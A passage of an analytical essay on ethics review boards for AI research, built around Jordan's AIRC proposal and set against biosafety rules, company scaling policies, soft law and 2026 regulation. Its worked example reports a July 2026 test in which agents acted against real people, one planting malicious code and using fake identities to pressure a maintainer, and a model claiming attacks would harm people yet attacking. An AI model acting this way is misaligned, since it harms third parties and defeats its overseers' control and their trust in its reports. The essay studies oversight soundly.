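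The exemption for commercial AI is the most worrying part of the table. Jordan seems to have modeled it on the NIH exemption for buying genetically modified rodents, but the NIH exemption doesn't cover experiments under its three strictest levels, and Jordan's has no such exception. A team could buy access to a powerful commercial model, let it act freely on the internet to see what it does, and argue that it was only researching the product's characteristics. The committee could close this loophole by exempting the purchase but still reviewing the experiment.

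Her treatment of kill switches has a drawback too, because a slow national committee would delay experiments that make AI safer. It still makes sense to ask for expert advice first, since a failed test could leave a powerful system running.

### Classifying a system before it exists

A biologist who wants to modify a known microbe can usually look up how it spreads and what treats it. The modification may have surprising effects, which is partly why Jordan based her proposal on biosafety, but a biosafety committee can start from existing measurements. Researchers who want to train a new AI model may not learn what it can do until they have trained it, so an AIRC reviewing their plan would have to assign a risk group based on a forecast of the model's abilities.

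In Jordan's scheme, committee staff would track amendments to projects so that a committee could revise its decision, but the scheme doesn't require it to do so at any particular point. A natural addition would be to classify each project again after training and before anyone connects the model to the outside world.

Jordan also presented a paper on risk metrics, *Designing Artificial Intelligence Review Boards*, at an IEEE symposium on technology and society in November 2019. The groups and levels above come from her FPF paper of the previous month. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the symposium paper in the Playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. It is one of seven references under Measure 1.1 in *Measure*, the part of the Playbook about choosing ways to measure risk.

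The listing shows that NIST considered the paper relevant, but not that it adopted Jordan's scheme, since none of the actions NIST suggests there use her risk groups. NIST also tells organizations to document any risk they will not or cannot measure and to justify leaving it unmeasured, which Jordan's groups don't provide for. An AIRC could ask for the same statement from researchers who don't yet know what their model will be able to do. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterward.

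### A worked example: the July 2026 test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it ran seven models as agents on simulated computer networks to solve hacking challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

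In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, was used in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

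The classification below uses Jordan's table to infer how her committees would have classified this test if an American university had proposed it. Neither Jordan nor AISI has made this judgment.

A committee that read only the plan might well have chosen AI group 2, because the network was simulated and the test had no human participants. The local committee could then have approved the test on its own. AISI itself had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

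Group 3 is the better choice. An agent with hacking skills and an open connection could do significant harm to people's welfare, and the countermeasures were immature because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The open internet is a clear case of a "minimally controlled, networked" environment. Jordan's example requires a self-replicating or self-correcting system, and an agent that tries another route when the first one fails is loosely self-correcting. The project would therefore have gone to the F-AIRC for advice on containment. Full review is harder to justify, because AISI could stop the agents and did so within an hour of the alert.

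The committee might also have treated a test of hacking ability as dual-use research, which Jordan would prefer the F-AIRC to handle. So even as a group 2 project, it could have gone to national reviewers.

Containment was the right subject for advice. AISI has since begun to build finer controls on network access and live monitoring, and staff must now justify any internet connection. Outside reviewers might not have demanded these measures beforehand, because open internet access was common practice in such tests and experts from the same field might have approved it without objection. It is more likely that a fresh review for each new model would have made AISI reconsider its earlier judgment.

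The committee couldn't have settled the matter by questioning the model, either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results. A board would need to see how a system behaves under realistic conditions, which is difficult when the experiment that would show this is the one awaiting approval.

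### How AI companies sort risk

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modeled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Jordan's scheme also draws on the biosafety levels, which is enough to explain the resemblance. According to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the version of the policy that took effect in October 2024 required level 2 protections for then-current models. It required level 3 for models that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or that could do AI research autonomously.

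Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines these levels as standards for safeguards, each a set of technical and operational measures. Jordan's groups describe how dangerous a project is, and her levels of review determine who examines it. She also wanted AI safety levels and containment manuals but didn't write them. A researcher with a group 3 project would therefore know which committees to approach but not which precautions to take.

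Anthropic has since moved away from numbered levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead relies on capability thresholds and on developers making a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for one set of protections, which includes access controls and filters on dangerous requests. It applies these when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

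Another threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It triggers comprehensive logging of Anthropic's own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to them unilaterally.

Anthropic has also found a way to act before a dangerous model exists. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced it had met the threshold for faster AI progress because of what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. An AIRC could likewise classify a project by what researchers expect the finished system to do.

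The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework suits the AISI test better than Jordan's groups do because it has a separate category for cybersecurity.

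The companies' thresholds would miss much of what concerns Jordan, because a loss of grammar or diagnostic skill, however large, would not count as a catastrophe. The thresholds also depend mostly on what a model can do, while her levels of review depend on where researchers deploy it. That difference mattered in July 2026, when AISI tested models without their developers' usual filters, in a configuration customers could not buy.

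## Who would give an AI review board its authority

An AIRC would achieve little if researchers could ignore it. In her 2021 article, Jordan points out that IRBs are effective because elected legislators delegated power to them by law. People who call for AI review boards borrow the idea of the IRB without that power. Few organizations that publish AI principles both propose boards and explain how they would work. Jordan asks whether soft law, meaning standards, codes and commitments that no government directly enforces, could give a board enough authority.

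### Degrees of hardness

Jordan takes part of her account of soft law from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, scholars of international law and politics, who treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Precision is how exactly the rules spell out what people must do. Obligation is how firmly the rules bind them. Delegation is how much power a third party has to interpret the rules and settle disputes. The Common Rule is fairly hard on all three, since it fixes the minimum size of a board, binds institutions whose studies the government supports, and lets the board reject a study. The Declaration of Helsinki also calls for a committee to review medical research, but it isn't binding international law.

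Jordan expects precision and obligation to matter most for AI research, and delegation to matter most for commercial AI, where firms stand to gain so much that they may cheat unless a neutral party is watching. Companies now do much of the most advanced research, so a board reviewing that research would probably need a neutral party too.

Soft law can still have real effects because people who break a shared norm may lose their reputation. Jordan describes how researchers police each other through review boards before a study, and afterward through peer review and journals that ask for evidence of approval. She calls this system robust but fallible. Her survey with Hill suggests that "robust" is too strong, at least in political science, where few of the journals that replied required such evidence.

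### Three ways a board without authority can fail

Jordan thinks the most important question about AI review is who should "hold the sword". She expects three kinds of trouble if there is no outside authority.

A board may keep reconstituting itself, because an organization can rewrite its own rules whenever demands or controversies shift. In an extreme case, Google announced an outside AI ethics board in late March 2019, and hundreds of employees petitioned the company to remove one member, the president of a conservative think tank. Google closed the whole board after about a week, according to Kaye in *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*. A university that takes federal money for research on people can't abolish its IRB so easily. As a stopgap, Jordan proposes that AI bodies rely on the rules of older organizations, such as mathematical congresses,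 whose members already accept those rules as good enough.

Competing sets of principles are another problem. When no law chooses between them, every organization can claim that its own list is the best, and companies can pick the one that suits them. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found 63 sets of AI principles. But Jordan also says that the ideas in these lists converge, which makes this the least serious of the three problems she raises. If most lists call for fairness, a board can do without a statute that chooses between them, but it still needs a way to decide what fairness requires of a particular project, and a statute might not settle that either.

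Finally, a board may expand its remit or let local interests capture it, because nobody has defined its job. Jordan's main example is the scope creep of IRBs, which partly undermines her argument, since IRBs had legal authority throughout. She blames ambiguous wording in the regulations as well as in soft law. Legal backing may be necessary to keep a board within its remit, but it isn't sufficient unless the law also clearly defines that remit.

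### Who sits on the board, and what counts as AI

Even a board with authority would need to know whom and what it governs. Doctors and lawyers have licenses and professional bodies that can discipline them, but Jordan finds no equivalent for the people who build AI. For research alone, she would include computer scientists, specialists in the subject under study, managers of computing clusters, cybersecurity staff and experts on export rules. Review of commercial products would add marketing staff, app developers and data engineers. She concludes that the group would be unmanageably large, even without the people a system affects.

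These professions also have different codes of ethics. Suppose a team builds a model that identifies when a shopper is most likely to give in to an advertisement. A computer scientist and an advertiser might each follow their own profession's code and disagree about whether to go ahead. Jordan asks whose code should take precedence and doesn't find an answer in soft law.

The definition of AI was unsettled as well. Draft laws named whole disciplines such as statistics, vague methods such as machine learning, and particular designs such as neural networks. In July 2021 the European Union, California and Singapore each used a different definition. Jordan expected a state body to impose one eventually.

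Jordan probably overstates the membership problem. A board doesn't need a permanent seat for every relevant profession, because it can call in specialists, as IRBs do. Her own AIRC would have needed only seven members. The disagreement between codes of ethics is harder to avoid, though a board with clear authority could at least reach a decision that both professions had to follow.

### Could AI copy the Forest Stewardship Council?

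Jordan's most hopeful precedent is the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies responsibly managed forests. It had no state power, and she credits its success to its relationship with the World Wildlife Fund and its reputation as an independent judge of whether other organizations followed environmental principles that many groups had agreed on.

She names four organizations that might do the same for AI: the IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery (a professional society), Partnership on AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Each would need the support of states that can impose penalties. She also mentions large consulting firms and FPF, her employer, which was then trying to set up a review board. Whoever took the lead would need a lot of capital and a way to protect its own and its first users' reputations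 if the system failed.

The comparison with timber omits the role of customers. A furniture shop can refuse wood without the FSC label, which gives a forest owner a reason to pay for certification. An AI research project usually has no customer when it starts. The nearest equivalents are the people who supply what researchers need, such as money, data or a place to publish, and a board could get its authority from any of them.

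Jordan ends by doubting that AI review boards could emerge from soft law alone. It's unclear who would take the first risk, and she expects the economic incentives to develop AI to overwhelm the goodwill of people in voluntary schemes. The guest editors of the special issue on soft law where her article appeared partly agreed. They wrote that soft law alone can't solve every problem and warned organizations not to spend money on programs they don't intend to enforce. They also asked how much more review a technology needs when companies release it to millions of people, if academics must go through an IRB. They wanted some form of approval beyond a company's internal controls but didn't say who should grant it.

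### FPF's board for company data

FPF tried to build a board around access to data. In 2019 it began a two-year project to define what ethics review at companies should involve. Kaye reported that it hadn't yet decided whether to use a board, outside experts or a community group. It then won a grant from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, to recruit a pool of reviewers who could form an independent board on demand. *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process* names Jordan's AIRC as one model. The board would review academic research that uses company data, which IRBs often don't cover.

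The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) announced its Ethical Data Use Committee in spring 2021. Its members would include ethicists, lawyers, technologists and academic researchers, who would train in data protection and AI and serve fixed terms. They would review projects before they started and recommend ways to reduce harm to individuals, groups and society, including discrimination. The committee would therefore have covered some of the group harms that IRBs leave out. But FPF's *Supporting Responsible Research and Data Protection* makes clear that the committee would only give advice, and no company had to ask for it. FPF's *FPF Ethical Data Use Committee will Support Research* announced a launch, but FPF was still looking for partners for a final pilot test. It offered them free, confidential reviews in return for feedback.

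The committee probably never became a regular service. Two years later, FPF's own researchers still found a clear demand for standardized review by a third party. Swauger and Blumenthal (2023), in *Data Sharing for Research*, wrote that the challenge "has remained unaddressed", and they left the committee off their list of FPF's resources on data sharing. FPF's other work on company data continued. The Sloan Foundation's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* (2021) lists Jordan as investigator on a $385,292 grant to speed up safe data sharing, and in 2022 she was first author of a playbook on the subject.

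For their 2023 report, Swauger and Blumenthal contacted 34 companies and interviewed 13, along with eight groups of researchers. They began with FPF's members, who are probably more careful about privacy than most companies. Even so, the internal review processes they analyzed all differed in important ways, such as who did the review, how long it took and what criteria it used. Representatives of Meta told them that, without clear regulation, companies had to make many of these decisions alone. The Meta team also considered university review boards an extra safeguard. But those boards may treat company data as outside their remit, so each side could rely on a review that the other hadn't done.

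FPF had money, a design and good contacts in industry, and it still doesn't seem to have established a lasting board, which fits Jordan's doubt. The evidence isn't conclusive, because new services fail for many reasons and Jordan had left by March 2022. But a company had little to gain from submitting a project it could approve itself, especially if the reviewers might object.

### Stanford makes funding conditional

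Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage because one of the university's large AI funding programs doesn't release money to researchers until they have completed the review. Their proposal must come with a statement of the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The statement must also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design follows those principles.

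The funding program first chooses the proposals it wants to support on merit. At least two faculty panelists then read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and can ask researchers to respond or revise. This is a practical answer to Jordan's worry about an unmanageably large board, because the panel drew on nine disciplines, from anthropology to computer science, without needing all of them for every project.

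Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, report on its first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel asked for changes or answers at least once from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29 percent). It eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panelists raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

In one large project, researchers planned AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, a question an IRB would probably not have raised. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to work with experts on educational equity.

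Another team was working on noninvasive ways to detect stress at work. The panel worried that employers or governments might use the technology for surveillance. It accepted the researchers' promise to explain their privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. That is a weak safeguard, since an employer that wants to monitor its staff can ignore the papers.

In a survey covering 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced their design. In interviews about 15 projects, only four researchers could name a concrete change, though six more expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. The study didn't measure what researchers thought beforehand, and some had applied to the program because it included the review. The figures show that researchers found the process useful, but not how much harm it prevented.

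All the respondents were willing to go through review again, but 37 percent of those whom the panel hadn't asked to revise would do so only if the program required it. A voluntary board would lose many of these people, and probably also the researchers who cared least about ethics.

Stanford's experience is the best evidence against Jordan's doubt, because a working board emerged there without a statute. Bernstein and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can change the process as they learn, while IRBs must follow complex regulations. But the board's authority is limited, since the funding program kept the final decision and the review doesn't reach researchers funded elsewhere. A company that pays for its own research has no outside funder that could withhold money.

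Companies can create their own boards. Microsoft, for example, set up an ethics review program for its researchers in 2013. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort report on interviews about internal review with 17 technical staff from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. They found well-developed oversight of models in finance and boards for reviewing algorithms in health care. Support from leaders and a connection to existing compliance work helped boards succeed, while financial pressure was the greatest obstacle. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common such boards are. But finance and health care are heavily regulated, so the pattern suggests that internal review works best where the law already supports it.

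More recent cases also support Jordan's view that voluntary authority is limited. In 2024, the Zurich committee spotted the main problems with the Reddit experiment but could only advise. In its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it will commit to alone, which roughly matches Jordan's prediction about economic incentives.

### Who can compel review in 2026

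Governments have become much more involved since Jordan wrote, but they mostly examine finished models. The least binding of the current schemes is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test systems "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Nobody can compel a signatory to submit to review, and the promise to test systems doesn't require anyone to approve a research project before it begins.

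The United States has a scheme that is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

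Jordan worried about boards that had principles but no power. The federal government has shown that it has the power, but its rules are obscure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the obligation is harder than the order states, and the precision is very low. A company can't easily tell what tests its model must pass, and the public can't tell whether the government applies the same test to everyone. Review under the framework also begins near a model's release, too late to cover the experiments that produced it.

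The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is hard law with a legal definition of AI, as Jordan expected. But it exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market or enters use. The European Commission can demand access to the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and can require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list may assess their own compliance, so even products get less outside review than Jordan expected from the draft she read in 2021.

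The research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try an experimental hiring system on real job applicants must submit a plan to a national market surveillance authority, which can refuse, although 30 days of silence counts as approval. In general, the company must also get the applicants' informed consent. This is close to what Jordan wanted, because a public body judges a particular experiment before it starts. But if the company trains the system on old applications in its own laboratory, the Act requires no such approval.

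Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed US legislation that would apply earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress passed such a law, a public authority could stop a dangerous system before it existed, as Jordan probably intended the F-AIRC to do. But the proposal covers only frontier companies, so a university team that gave a commercial model unrestricted internet access would still not need anyone's permission.

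David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Jordan had also warned about capture, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of an executive who helps write the rules for his own industry. The charge would be more convincing if the rules mainly burdened smaller competitors, but Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too. The risk of capture would depend largely on who chose and paid the evaluators, since people who work inside a company every day may come to see its projects as the company does.
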